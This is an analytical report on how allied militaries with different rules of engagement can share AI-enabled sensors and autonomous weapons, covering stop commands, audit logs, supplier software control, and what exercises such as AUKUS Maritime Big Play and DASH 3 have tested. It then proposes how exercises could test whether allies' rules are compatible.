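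A method of control is also harder to check than a cluster bomb. Ground crew can see whether a cluster bomb is on an aircraft, but an operator can change a control setting after an inspection. Requests are harder to isolate too. Asking for a cluster bomb is a distinct act, whereas a radar feed that runs continuously into a partner's automatic weapon works rather like a standing request for every strike the weapon makes.

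The duty to notify also suits military AI. A cautious state could tell its partners in advance that it will ask for help against an attacker, but will never request a strike that lacks human approval when there is time to get it. It could also press them to adopt the same practice. This would not require a treaty, and the Dutch letters of intent would be a natural place for it.

### Giving each ally the tasks its rules allow

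The simplest approach is to let each ally keep its own rules and assign it tasks that fit them. An ally that permits automatic fire can defend against incoming missiles, while one that requires human approval handles reconnaissance or slower targets. Commanders in Kabul did much the same when they called in contingents with more flexible rules.

Dividing tasks this way can breed resentment. In Afghanistan, some officers called the restricted contingents "rations-consumers", because they used supplies and space without making much difference to the fighting. The allies with the loosest rules would do most of the shooting and take most of the blame for mistakes. If a permissive ally left, its departure could leave a task that none of the remaining forces may do. The coalition would also still have to decide whose data a weapon may use after assigning it to an ally.

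### Separate areas and times

A coalition can instead separate its members' forces by area or by time. German troops in Afghanistan stayed largely in the north, where Germany led. On the plain, one ally's drone could hunt radars on a bounded mission until four o'clock, and the other ally's patrols could enter at five. Software can enforce a boundary or a time limit fairly reliably, and an investigator can check afterwards whether it was kept.

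The enemy can cross the boundary between sectors. In 2009, American reinforcements in southern Afghanistan pushed insurgents north into the German area, where violence rose sharply. Germany then loosened some of its restrictions. A missile flying at 300 metres a second would cross a sector 15 kilometres wide in 50 seconds, leaving ministers no time to loosen theirs. Separation therefore suits patrols and planned strikes better than air defence.

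It also breaks up forces that need to stay together. When Afghan battalions with German mentors went to fight in the south, east or west, the mentors stayed behind. An uncrewed vehicle that relies on an ally's sensors could likewise lose access to them at the edge of its sector.

### Should the strictest rule win?

Oktenli proposes that a shared system default to the most restrictive rule any participating state has declared. A cautious ally could then connect its radar without worrying about contributing to a strike its own rules forbid. The default is also sensible when the software cannot tell which rule applies and the target, such as a parked lorry, will still be there in ten minutes.

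Finding the strictest rule is not as simple as finding the strictest ally, because states are cautious about different things. Suppose the two allies on the plain declare these rules:

| | Permissive ally | Cautious ally | Strictest combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Nowhere within 500 metres of a road | Anywhere on the plain | Nowhere within 500 metres of a road |
| Approval | Once, before the mission | A colonel, for each strike | A colonel, for each strike |
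| If the link fails | Carry on until four o'clock | Hold fire | Hold fire |

The combined rules are stricter than either ally's own. The cautious ally lets its colonel approve a strike near a road after a careful look, but the combined rules forbid it. Adding members makes a block more likely. If each state independently has a 10% chance of having a rule that blocks a given task, the chance that at least one of three states blocks it is 27% (1 − 0.9³). With 16 states, the number that had more than 500 troops in Afghanistan at the end of 2009, the chance is 81%. Real caveats overlap, which would lower that figure, but each new ally would still add weapons while further restricting how the coalition can use them.

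The default can also leave everybody undefended. In the naval case, every interceptor would have to wait until an officer on the frigate answered. The missile would arrive before then, and it might well hit the frigate and kill sailors from the cautious ally, whose principles the default is meant to protect.

A strictest-rule default would also give each member more power than a red card does. A red card lets a country withhold its own forces, while a strictest-rule default would let one government hold back all the others' forces, even in their own defence. Allies with more permissive rules would have good reason to keep their best weapons off the shared network. The result might resemble Afghanistan, where an American-led counter-terrorism operation ran beside the NATO mission under a separate chain of command, and the German parliament's mandates largely kept German troops out of it.

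These objections rule out the default as a general rule, but a narrower version could still work. It would count only the states that supply the data, the weapon or the command for a particular strike, and it would apply only to strikes that can wait. The allies would agree an exception for incoming missiles before the operation. The cautious government might authorise automatic fire, inside a set area, at anything that approaches a ship at an altitude below 100 metres and a speed above 200 metres a second. Fishing boats and airliners on their normal routes do not fit that description, but a friendly fighter might, so the crew would also need to know where friendly fighters were.

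Such an exception is a bounded mission, so the cautious ally would be accepting for missiles what it refuses for boats and lorries. Several governments have left room for this by telling the UN that direct control is not always necessary. If a government refuses even this exception, its partners will at least know before they sail that they must deal with the missiles without its data.

### Rules that a machine can read

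Both the strictest-rule default and automatic task assignment need software that can read the members' rules. Oktenli would have each state declare its limits in machine-readable form. The version in Global Security Review covers which kinds of engagement a state's systems may carry out, what triggers human review, and how to recall a pending action. The table above contains most of what such a declaration needs, but it lacks an expiry date and a rule about what partners may do with the state's data. The network would check the declarations before assigning a weapon, so it could catch conflicts that arise when a ship is replaced or a rule changes overnight.

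Much of what governments write in rules of engagement is hard to translate into software. The rules for German troops required an attack to be under way or "imminent". A soldier can interpret that word, but a programmer would have to define it as a distance, a speed or a number of seconds. Parties in a coalition government may have agreed on such a word because each could read it in its own way, so asking them for a number would reopen the argument. Unofficial caveats could not go into the database at all, since nobody has written them down.

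Declarations would also go out of date. When the German defence minister relaxed the limits on offensive operations in 2009, members of the parliament's defence committee apparently did not find out until July, and a partner's database might not have been updated any sooner.

Newer networks create a harder problem because of how they combine data. *NATO's digital arsenal*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, describes the change. Link 16, NATO's established system for sharing battlefield data, carries tracks that one radar or ship has already processed, so each track could in principle be labelled with which country may use it and for what. Newer systems, such as Ukraine's Delta, pool raw data instead. Software can then detect a target by combining faint echoes that each radar would have discarded as clutter. If three countries' radars found a missile that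 none could have found alone, the label would have to name all three. Applying only the rules of states that contribute to a strike would then exclude hardly any members, and the strictest rule would again apply almost everywhere.

### Would states disclose their rules?

Oktenli wants allies to publish their authority profiles, but warns that visible differences between national rules would hand an enemy "a map of where the alliance hesitates". These aims conflict. If a state publishes that its weapons need a colonel's approval whenever a civilian vehicle is within 200 metres, the enemy will park its radars beside buses to delay an attack.

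Confidential disclosure among allies is more realistic than public disclosure, and it has a precedent. In Afghanistan, states told NATO and the other contingents about their caveats but kept many rules of engagement classified. A state could publish its general position and confirm that it has a stop mechanism, then give partners the distances, times and approval ranks for a single operation. These details would expire when the operation ended.

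A state that distrusts some of its partners could disclose still less. Its own software could hold the rule and answer each request from the network with "yes", "no" or "ask an officer", without giving a reason. Partners could work out much of the rule from enough answers, as an enemy could by probing, but that would take time. The bigger drawback is that commanders cannot plan around a rule they have not seen. They would discover a refusal only when they needed the shot, which is why the unstated caveats in Afghanistan were so damaging. An ally that will not tell even the operation's commander what its weapons may do should probably not supply a link that the others depend on.

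### A common way to stop

Allies that cannot agree on when a weapon may fire might still agree on how to stop it. Oktenli suggests a common, tested procedure for halting any member's system. If an officer on one ship realised that another country's weapon was about to attack a fishing boat, the officer could send the stop command directly instead of having to find someone on the other ship to send it.

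A shared stop command also goes further than a red card, because it lets one state halt another's forces. The allies would have to agree on who may send the command, who may reverse it and what "stop" means. A drone can hold fire and keep circling, but an interceptor already in flight can only carry on, turn away or destroy itself. Switching off a ship's gun while the ship is under attack may be the most dangerous choice. Separate commands for "hold fire" and "shut down", each limited to one weapon or one area, would be safer than a single stop command.

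A stop command that works on every allied weapon would be extremely valuable to an enemy who learned to imitate it. Each command would need to be authenticated with codes that differ between weapons and change often, which makes it harder for an ally to use in a hurry. Jamming can also block the command entirely. A common stop command is worth having for slow weapons with a working link, but it can't replace limits stored on the weapon itself.

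### Recording which rule applied

Oktenli's shared system would also log which country's rule it applied when it acted. The Cove suggests something similar for Australian units. An operator would read out an AI system's recommendation with its confidence score, the model's name and the data source, and the commander would acknowledge each item before authorising a strike. The unit would flag targets that a partner had provided or that came from a recently updated model. A post-strike record would include all of this for review.

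The article also offers a script of five questions for the legal officer, including whether Australian rules of engagement authorise the strike regardless of the standard built into the partner's tool. That is the right question, but the legal officer in the article's scenario has only thirty seconds to advise, or six seconds per question. A unit could answer the rules of engagement question before the operation and leave the thirty seconds for questions that depend on the target.

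A log does not prevent harm by itself, and its value depends on who writes and keeps it. After the Hawija strike, the Dutch detachment commander ticked "no" on the form that asked about suspected civilian harm because he had seen no "hard evidence", while the Americans were finding such harm plausible. For years the Dutch military said that its video of the aftermath had been recorded over because it showed nothing important. The video turned up at a military base in 2025 and showed widespread destruction. Software should therefore write the log automatically, and every state that contributed to the strike should keep a copy.

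Some governments may not want a shared log, because it makes it hard to claim they didn't know about a partner's unlawful strikes. But a cautious ally could also use the log to learn that a partner's weapon was hitting the wrong boats in time to withdraw its data.

### When one ally supplies the software

All these arrangements rely on software to do what each state has declared, and allies often can't check that it does. At their 2026 summit in Ankara, NATO members promised to make their drones, AI models and battlefield computing work together. The Government Reference Architecture, American software for operating and integrating drones, is one candidate for a common standard. It is nominally open source, but ECFR reports that the US Air Force controls its integration, updates and distribution, and that European manufacturers say they cannot see substantial parts of the code. A government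 that adopted the software as supplied could not verify exactly what it enabled on its own drones. If the government required a colonel to approve each strike, for example, it might have to rely on the supplier's assurance that the drone would wait for approval.

The need for a supplier's consent can also add a caveat that the buyer did not write. When Britain and France gave Ukraine Storm Shadow and SCALP cruise missiles, Ukraine could not at first use them against targets inside Russia, because the mission-planning software and data fell under American export rules and needed Washington's approval. In that case the supplier's rule was stricter than the donors', but a supplier could also loosen a setting by changing a default or lowering the threshold for a match. The Cove recommends that Australia decide when an update to an AI targeting aid should trigger a fresh legal review, since the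 model may behave differently after retraining or replacement.

ECFR proposes opening the source code to every participating government and having an independent multinational body certify and distribute it, much as the Linux Foundation looks after the core of the Linux operating system. If the United States refused, European countries, Canada and Ukraine would build their own system. This would be expensive, but ECFR thinks it may still cost less than dependence. Open code would let each government confirm that a drone's software requires human approval when it should. It would reveal much less about which lorries the drone would mistake for radars, because that depends on the trained model. Certification would also slow updates, which is a problem against an enemy who changes tactics every few weeks.

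A simpler safeguard would leave most of the shared software unchanged. Each state could write its own small, separate program that would have to give permission before the state's weapons could fire or its data could be sent to a partner's weapon. At a few thousand lines of code, the program would be much easier to inspect than a whole command system. It could not tell whether the system had mistaken a lorry for a radar, but it would prevent a supplier's update from removing the requirement for an officer's approval before a weapon fires.

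## What have joint exercises tested so far?

The exercises that governments have described publicly have mostly tested whether allied equipment connects and whether one country's crew can operate another's craft. They provide much less evidence about what happens when allies disagree over who may use force.

### Operating another navy's craft

Australia, Britain and the United States have run a series of naval experiments called Maritime Big Play for about three years. The series belongs to Pillar II, the part of the AUKUS pact that covers advanced technology. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, its aims include jointly operating uncrewed craft and sharing maritime data.

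Naval Technology reports that one of the first demonstrations took place in Portugal, where the Royal Navy controlled an Australian vessel during a multinational exercise. In October 2024 the partners took part in Autonomous Warrior, an exercise in Jervis Bay, Australia. Hundreds of military and industry staff operated 30 systems over a month, according to the Australian Defence Ministers' *AUKUS Pillar II in action at Exercise Autonomous Warrior 2024* (2024). The Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements* adds that operators in the United States controlled craft near Jervis Bay, while operators at Jervis Bay controlled craft off the American coast.

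The distances grew the following July at Talisman Sabre, a large exercise in Australia. Personnel there operated an extra-large underwater vehicle that was in Britain, according to the Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year's successes* (2026). Naval Today's *AUKUS partners test underwater autonomous systems* reports that the Australians also demonstrated handing control of the mission back to the British. The handback is the most interesting step for human control because an operator who takes over a craft also inherits its settings.

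At the same exercise, the partners and Japan used sound signals to give tasks to a large underwater vehicle. Radio travels poorly through seawater, so such craft are often out of contact even when nobody is jamming them. That summer, they also tested launching a drone from thousands of kilometres away. Once airborne, the drone collected targeting data for all four countries, which is the first step in shared targeting. The Royal Navy did not explain what each country was allowed to do with the data.

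The governments announced that remote control had worked, but gave no figures for how long a handover took or how often the link failed. They also did not report whether a craft kept its settings when its operator changed. Their descriptions of the handovers don't mention weapons, so the crews may never have had to ask whose permission a craft needed to fire.

### The live strike off Australia

The next Maritime Big Play exercise did include a weapon. More than 200 military personnel, scientists and industry staff from the three countries tested about 30 systems off Australia's east coast, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence tests cutting edge autonomous capabilities during AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026). They used an Australian one-way attack munition, OWL-B, to strike a target at range. They also fitted new payloads to Speartooth, a large uncrewed underwater vehicle,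 and tested electronic warfare and deception equipment.

This exercise began in late 2025. Oktenli's article in Global Security Review dates it to February 2026, which is when the ministry published its announcement.

The ministry did not disclose whether a person picked the target or the munition found it, who approved the launch, whether anybody could have called the munition off, or where the targeting data came from. The public record is consistent with Australians finding the target, approving the strike and launching the munition, so that no other country's rules needed to apply. It is also consistent with a British or American sensor finding the target, in which case one ally's data would have guided another's weapon, as with the three warships.

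Maritime Big Play moved to San Diego in October 2026. Shortly beforehand, the Australian Defence Ministers' *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026) revealed new payloads for three kinds of uncrewed craft. The payloads included supply caches, aerial drones and sea mines, and some of the new payloads were due to be used in the exercise. Mines would complicate the question of authority because they can detonate without further human approval. An ally that controlled the vehicle for an afternoon could leave behind a weapon that stays active for much longer.

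A British company presented software at the San Diego exercise that divides tasks among underwater vehicles. The vehicles rely less on central command, which helps when communications are poor, according to Newsroom America's *UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026), which draws on British government material. If such software ever assigned strikes among several navies' vehicles, it would have to account for which vehicles may accept which tasks. The British account covers responsiveness and reliability but not national rules.

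Two companies gave a more detailed account of another multinational exercise off California that month. A British uncrewed boat launched several American underwater vehicles, which made simulated attacks on surface targets beyond the horizon. According to MarineLink's *SubSea Craft, NSI Demonstrate Autonomous Systems in Maritime Exercise* (2026), the companies integrated, tested and demonstrated the boat and vehicles together within 48 hours. They reported repeated successful runs. If one ally's weapon can be fitted to another's boat in two days, the equipment may be ready long before lawyers agree who can authorise its use.

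The Royal Navy's aims for 2026 also concentrated on equipment, including common command-and-control software, a shared baseline for autonomous systems and a simulated test environment. Oktenli considers the software and the baseline necessary, but points out that neither gives commanders a clear statement of what each ally's systems may engage. The simulated environment could help here, since changing a rule in a simulation is easy and endangers nobody.

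### Sharing AI models

The three countries have also tested AI outside Maritime Big Play. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory organised their first joint trial, in which Australian, British and American systems formed a single swarm to detect and track military targets. The teams exchanged AI models and retrained some in flight, according to Shephard Media's *UK plays host to inaugural AUKUS Pillar 2 AI and autonomy trial*.

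Retraining a model in flight is technically impressive but worrying for a bounded mission, because it can change the target profile after launch. In a coalition, the new model could also come from another country, whose lawyers reviewed it for a different purpose. The published aim of this trial was to detect and track targets, so a bad update would have produced a false track rather than a wrong strike.

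The partners took related technology to Project Convergence, a series of US Army experiments. According to the Australian trade site EX2, officials said afterwards that the coalition no longer trained its systems only on American operational data. More varied data should help software recognise objects it would otherwise misidentify, but a country still has to measure whether it does.

Talisman Sabre in 2025 came closer to the use of force. The three countries used autonomous aircraft, vehicles and boats to disrupt and delay an amphibious landing at Shoalwater Bay. The Australian Department of Defence said personnel carried out simulated strikes "under the direction of a military headquarters". It did not specify whether the headquarters approved each strike or set limits in advance, or whether participants from the three countries had different rules.

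In another part of the exercise, AI on an Australian patrol aircraft analysed data from all three countries' sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines. The ministry said the AI could help find submarines faster than human operators could alone, but gave no times or error rates. Using software to detect submarines from this combined data raises the same labelling problem as pooling radar data.

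*Australian soldiers trial drone-swarming tactics in the UK* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that by June 2026 soldiers from the three armies were in English woodland using drones that could pick out targets autonomously. A person may still have had to approve any attack, but the trial brought the three armies close to the point where their rules could differ.

The announced result of a trilateral experiment at Keen Sword 27, an exercise in Japan, was also interoperability. Australian, Japanese and American personnel demonstrated that their autonomous maritime systems could work together, as Australian Defence Magazine's *Trilateral experiment tests autonomous maritime systems* (2026) reports.

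### NATO's exercises in Portugal

NATO members test uncrewed craft on a larger scale each year at REPMUS, a Portuguese-led exercise south of Lisbon. In 2025 the organisers combined it for the first time with Dynamic Messenger, a NATO exercise that uses new technology in a more realistic operation.

Accounts of the exercise's size vary. UK Defence Journal's *Ukraine directs forces against NATO warships off Portugal* cites figures from NATO's Allied Maritime Command of about 3,800 personnel and 260 systems from 22 countries, with observers from 13 more. The European Defence Agency's *EDA, NATO enable real-world testing of unmanned systems* (2025) gives 24 countries and some 300 uncrewed platforms. Part of the difference may be that the agency's figures cover 1 to 26 September, while the NCIA (2025), NATO's communications agency, says the combined exercise began on 8 September.

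The participants practised clearing mines, operating under water, countering uncrewed vehicles and commanding mixed forces. In one scenario, allied uncrewed boats simulated a swarm attack on a harbour, and American operators sent their own uncrewed craft to disrupt it. Defense-Aerospace's *European Navies Test Undersea Drone Technology in REPMUS and Dynamic Messenger Trials* also mentions two submarines and seventeen warships. Ukrainians led the "red team", the group that plays the enemy, according to Navy Leaders' *REPMUS 2025 and Dynamic Messenger Taking Giant Strides Towards NATO Interoperability* (2025). Their attacks were probably more realistic than those of most exercise opponents, since Ukraine has used uncrewed boats against real warships.

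Navy Leaders identifies shared data standards as another main theme. The Royal Navy reports that its personnel tried out various command-and-control situations for uncrewed systems. These could have included practising how to get approval for an attack, but the navy does not say so. At a separate exercise on coalition data exchange, British personnel worked on sharing information between crewed and uncrewed craft.

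More than twenty countries took part, so some participants surely had different national rules on using force. A simulated attack may not reveal those differences, because nobody needs permission from their capital to fire a simulated missile. The organisers may also have given everybody the same exercise rules for simplicity. The figures they publicised cover only people, craft and countries, so it is hard to judge how well the defence of the harbour worked, let alone who would have been allowed to carry it out.

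### Battle planning in seconds

There are much better numbers for a trial on land, although it tested planning, not weapons. The Royal Australian Air Force describes it as a coalition trial in which AI cut battle planning from minutes to seconds and people stayed in charge. It doesn't name the trial, but its description closely matches DASH 3, an American experiment in Las Vegas in September 2025. The participants in DASH 3 came from the United States, Canada and Britain, so it was not an Australian trial.

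DASH is a US Air Force series on how software can help battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley writes that six industry teams and one military team worked with operators from the three countries in DASH 3 to produce courses of action, which are outline plans for a problem such as striking a distant target or moving aircraft to a new base. The US Air Force compared the software's plans with people's plans.

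An earlier experiment, DASH 2, tested the narrower task of choosing the best weapon for a target that somebody had already identified.

| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match a weapon to a target | Plan a course of action |
| People's time | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| AI's time | About 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| People's plans | 3 options | 48% viable and tactically valid |
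| AI's plans | 10 options, not all viable | 97% viable and tactically valid, for the best tool |

The DASH 3 comparison favors the machines, because the 97% is the best tool's result while the 48% seems to describe people in general. A fairer comparison would be between the best tool and the best human planners, or between the average tool and the average planner. It is also hard to tell how precise the figures are without knowing how many plans the Air Force judged. A sample of only 30 plans, 29 of them good, would give about 97%.

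The published times are also not quite consistent. Colonel Ohlund, who led the experiment, said the software was up to 90% faster, but cutting 90% from 19 minutes leaves almost two minutes, not the reported time of less than one. The two figures may refer to different tasks, and either would be a large improvement.

Ohlund gave several other caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers gave people problems outside their usual training and put them under time pressure. One participant, with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked from unclassified approximations of real weapons data. The company behind the best tool had also reorganised the briefing material so that its software could read it, and an enemy would not always leave time to do that. None of the six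 companies' tools was ready for operational use, and drawing up a course of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

DASH 3 was also a weak test of how the tools handled weather, which the simulation could not fully include. Organisers instead announced effects such as airfield closures by hand. After DASH 2, a Space Force general had described the kind of mistake the software made, such as choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence that the tools had stopped making such mistakes. The organisers did report seeing no hallucinations, meaning outputs that the AI had made up.

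The trial provides less evidence about human control than about planning speed. People made the final decisions, but the main result measures the software's recommendations rather than what people chose. The figures do not show how often operators accepted bad plans or rejected good ones. One American participant described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a starting point, which suggests that operators examined them.

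The volume of options could make such examination difficult. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. At about 300 solutions per problem, an officer who spent 45 seconds on each solution would need three hours and 45 minutes for a single problem. If 70% of the solutions were valid, as one tool's were, the officer would have to find the 90 invalid ones. In practice, the software would have to rank the solutions and the officer would look at the top few, which raises the earlier worry that a machine has narrowed the choice before anyone approves it.

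DASH 3 brought together operators from three countries but apparently did not test their countries' different rules. All of them received about 20 pages of briefing, which ranged from the commander's intent to statistics on missiles and jammers. The Air Force judged plans by whether they were viable and tactically valid, and its accounts mention no national caveats. A plan might therefore have counted as a success even if it sent a Canadian aircraft on a strike that Canada would refuse.

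### Has anyone tested conflicting rules?

No public account has come to light of an exercise in which organisers deliberately made allies' national rules conflict.

The nearest precedent is a decision aid that led an operator through the steps of a strike. Hou, Ho and Dunwoody (2021), in *IMPACTS*, report positive feedback from experts who took part in a large exercise with it. The aid checked each proposed strike against the law of armed conflict and built-in rules of engagement, and the operator could not release a weapon until every step was complete. It was part of a command system that combined technology from four countries and let one person control uncrewed craft in the air, on land, at sea and under water. The exercise was probably Autonomous Warrior 2018, which Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues (2019) describe in their presentation *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at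 Autonomous Warrior 2018*.

That aid is good evidence that engineers can build a check on authority into an allied command system. There is no sign that the aid held separate rules for each country. If it had, the exercise could have shown what the system did when one country's rules permitted a strike and another's did not.

Allies may have run such a test in secret. EX2's *EX Autonomous Warrior becomes AUKUS Maritime Big Play* calls the series a set of classified experiments, and governments would have good reason to hide the results from an enemy. Ministries also write press releases to publicise successes, so if the releases don't mention conflicting rules, that is only weak evidence that nobody tested them.

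The research request from US Air Force headquarters, which Air University published, is slightly stronger evidence. Officers would have less reason to ask how to coordinate several countries' rules if they already had a good answer from a classified exercise, but one office does not always know what another has tested.

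## How could an exercise show whether two approaches are compatible for an operation?

Two states' approaches are compatible for an operation if their forces can do the task in time without either state doing, or unlawfully assisting, anything its own rules forbid. To test this, the organisers of an exercise have to create situations in which the two states' rules conflict, because a demonstration in which every craft obeys its remote operator can succeed without any such conflict arising.

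NATO wants its members to deploy autonomous systems together and "effectively manage different levels of autonomy". The shared testing this depends on is still patchy, according to the NATO Association of Canada. We found no published procedure for testing allies' rules against each other, so the one described here is a proposal. It draws most on the work of HFM-330, a NATO research group that spent four years studying how people can keep meaningful control over AI systems. The group's report, which NATO released on 14 January 2026, contains 17 approaches in areas from technical design to training, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*.

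Boardman and McNeish draw on the group's work in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* to give a good reason for testing allied systems together. People may control each system separately but lose that control when the systems interact. In the naval example, B's officers controlled their destroyer's weapons and A's officers controlled their radar, yet nobody decided that A's radar should help sink the small boat.

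### Turning rules into events

The organisers first define the operation. The three warships, for example, might have to defend one another beside the shipping lane for 30 days against missiles, drones and fast boats, with up to three threats at once. The organisers also record which ships take part, which software versions they run and which rules of engagement apply. The result will hold only for that operation. The pass marks should also be agreed at this stage, because governments that hope to announce a success will be tempted to choose easier ones later.

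Each state then writes its rule as a condition and a permitted act. General descriptions are not enough, even between close allies. Most Western armies say they follow mission command, for example, but there are "considerable differences in its implementation", according to research that Hepworth and colleagues quote in *Meaningful human command*. The three naval rules might look like this:

| State | Condition | Permitted act | If approvals cannot get through |
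|---|---|---|---|
| A | A's weapon would fire, or A's radar found the target | Fire once an officer from A agrees | Hold fire |
| B | The object matches the target profile inside the set area | Fire at once | Carry on |
| C | C's captain judges that an attack is under way | Fire at once | Carry on |

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) goes further and proposes turning rules of engagement and mission plans into clauses that software can execute, after a legal officer reviews them. The system would return a record of each verdict. The worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and the proposal leaves lethal weapons for a later paper, so it is an untested design that a coalition could borrow from. For an exercise, a spreadsheet could do the same job.

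With the rules in this form, somebody can search for situations in which they conflict. Suppose there are three kinds of threat, three radars that might detect the threat, three ships that might fire, two places (inside or outside B's set area) and two states of the approval channel (working or jammed). That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 combinations. If C's captain regards every threat as an attack, the rules conflict in 18 of them. In each of the 18, A's radar found the target, and another state's ship may fire at once under its own rule but must wait under A's.

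The approval channel is jammed in nine of the 18, so A's officer cannot answer. In three of the other nine, a missile arrives before the officer's answer. The search therefore finds the hardest cases before any ships are booked. It also exposes vague rules. If two officers from C disagree about whether a speedboat's turn counts as an attack, C has to settle that before its allies can plan around it.

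The organisers turn the clashes into staged events, each with a correct response worked out beforehand:

| Event | Where the rules clash | Correct response under the declared rules |
|---|---|---|
| A's radar finds a missile and B is best placed to fire | B may fire at once, but A requires approval | B waits for A's officer |
| A's radar finds a drone and B is best placed to fire | The same, with more time | B waits for A's officer |
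| The radars of A and C both track a small boat | The merged track may hide A's condition | B waits for A's officer |
| A takes over B's uncrewed boat in automatic mode | A may not use that mode | A's operator switches the boat to approval first |

An experiment on cars shows how to stage such events without giving them away. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers in a simulator with a partly automated car. In every automated run, the car silently failed to detect a motorcyclist and would have hit the rider unless the driver intervened. The researchers varied the motorcyclist's position in a balanced order so that drivers could not learn it. Their framework for designing such experiments begins with a scenario in which the operator and the automation may conflict. An allied exercise also needs scenarios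 in which two operators may conflict with each other.

### Table-top, simulation, then live

A table-top discussion comes first because it costs little to run. Officers and lawyers from each state go through the list of events and explain what they would do. This format is well established. UNIDIR ran regional table-top exercises in 2020 and 2021 in which 198 experts from 75 countries discussed autonomy at different steps of targeting. SIPRI (2024) describes an exercise in which SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, gathered 25 military lawyers and government advisers, along with some outside experts, to work through fictional scenarios using variations on two imaginary weapons, the Alpha-100 and the Beta-100. Changing one feature at a time is a good way to find where two governments begin to disagree. For the warships, the organisers could move the speedboat closer to the group,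 then take away its radio, then put a visible gun on it.

The table-top should also include the kinds of briefing armies already use. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) describe the US Army's confirmation brief, in which subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent, and the back brief, in which they explain in detail how they will carry it out. In a coalition, A's officers could brief B's officers on what B's weapon will do. Both sides would learn more from mistakes in that briefing than from a discussion of principles.

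Simulation comes next, because a discussion cannot establish that a referral takes 90 seconds. The real network software runs with simulated missiles, and real officers sit at the consoles. Helmer, who works on testing at an American university laboratory, warns that nobody yet has a validated way to simulate people. The warning appears in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024), a record of a session at a summit in Seoul. The coalition should therefore use computers alone to check thousands of times whether the network keeps A's label on a merged track, but it needs crews to test anything that depends on attention, judgement or speed of reply.

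Leaving people out of the second kind of test can reverse the result. Helmer and colleagues point out that an AI with 95% accuracy may be less reliable in use than one with 90% accuracy if operators find its errors harder to repair. If operators correct one in ten of the first system's errors and seven in ten of the second's, the first reaches 95.5% accuracy and the second 97%. Many designs assume that a person will correct the machine, but according to Helmer, testers generally do not check that assumption and often ignore the possibility that the person will overrule a correct choice.

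Live trials at sea come last, and a few can be enough. They don't need to involve firing weapons, but they must use the actual radios under jamming. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper from the research institute fortiss, explains that if a stop command does not have to travel over the kind of link the operation will have, the study tests an interface that will fail when the enemy denies the link. The white paper adds that a network handover proven in one country's testbed does not by itself survive a multinational deployment.

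### What to measure

HFM-330 describes human control as the ability to make informed choices in time to influence an AI system, to produce a wanted effect or prevent an unwanted one. Boardman and McNeish list six dimensions of this control: freedom to choose, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. Each is a matter of degree, so a person can have a lot of one and little of another, and the amounts change during an operation.

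The group also drafted requirements that engineers could test. One requires a system to give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, decide and act. The original brackets mark where each project must supply its own number, along with its own acceptance test, usually with real users in a live or simulated setting. The details of an operation can determine some of the bracketed values. For the missile, the time allowed for the person and the interceptor's flight must together fit within 67 seconds.

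These requirements concern people and the system they use. They do not cover an ally who obeys its own rules while helping a partner to break them. The table adapts the published measures where it can and adds what the definition of compatibility requires:

| Measure | What the umpires record | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements completed in time | Whether the weapon fires early enough to stop the threat | Adapted from the NATO group's requirement on time |
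| Acts outside a state's rule | Each use of force that the acting state's own rule forbids | New; follows from the definition of compatibility |
| Forbidden assistance | Each strike that uses a state's data or crew against that state's rule | New; follows from the definition of compatibility |
| Time to stop across nations | Seconds from one state's order until another state's weapon ceases | Ability to intervene is a published measure; timing it between allies is new |
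| Operators' understanding | Whether operators correctly predict that the machine will fire, hold or ask | Adapted from the NATO group's dimension of prediction |
| Record of authority | Whether the log shows who authorised what, and under which rule | Adapted from published audit measures and Oktenli's proposed log |

Forbidden assistance here means help that went against a state's own rule. Lawyers would have to judge separately whether it was also unlawful.

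An exercise could ask operators how much control they felt, but that is only one of three measures in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023). The other two are whether the person had the expertise, time and awareness to decide well, and whether, looking back, they found that the team's behaviour matched their values. Eight soldiers tried the approach in virtual reality, working with simulated robots on a search-and-rescue mission. They reported feeling less in control when they didn't know what an out-of-sight robot was doing. A's officers would be in much the same position with B's weapons.

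But feeling in control is a poor measure of having control. In the driving experiment, higher ratings for control went with slower reactions to the car's failures, the opposite of what George and colleagues had expected. The drivers were a small group from one university, and the researchers treat the findings as preliminary. Still, if officers could feel most in control when they are slowest to act, a questionnaire should not decide whether a coalition passes. Just before the weapon acts, officers could instead write down what it will do, and umpires could then mark their predictions right or wrong.

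The organisers should not add the measures into one score. A separate pass mark for each measure is safer for a coalition, because good logs do not make up for an interceptor that fires too late. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) combines its measures of control using illustrative weights of 25% for understanding, 25% for prediction, 30% for override, 10% for time and 10% for audit, so a weapon that nobody can stop could still score 70%. The paper found no published evidence on what the weights should be. Its scoring of override is more useful. A system gets full marks only if a designated operator can always abort, and half marks if the abort command depends on a channel that may be unavailable.

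### The three warships in two rounds

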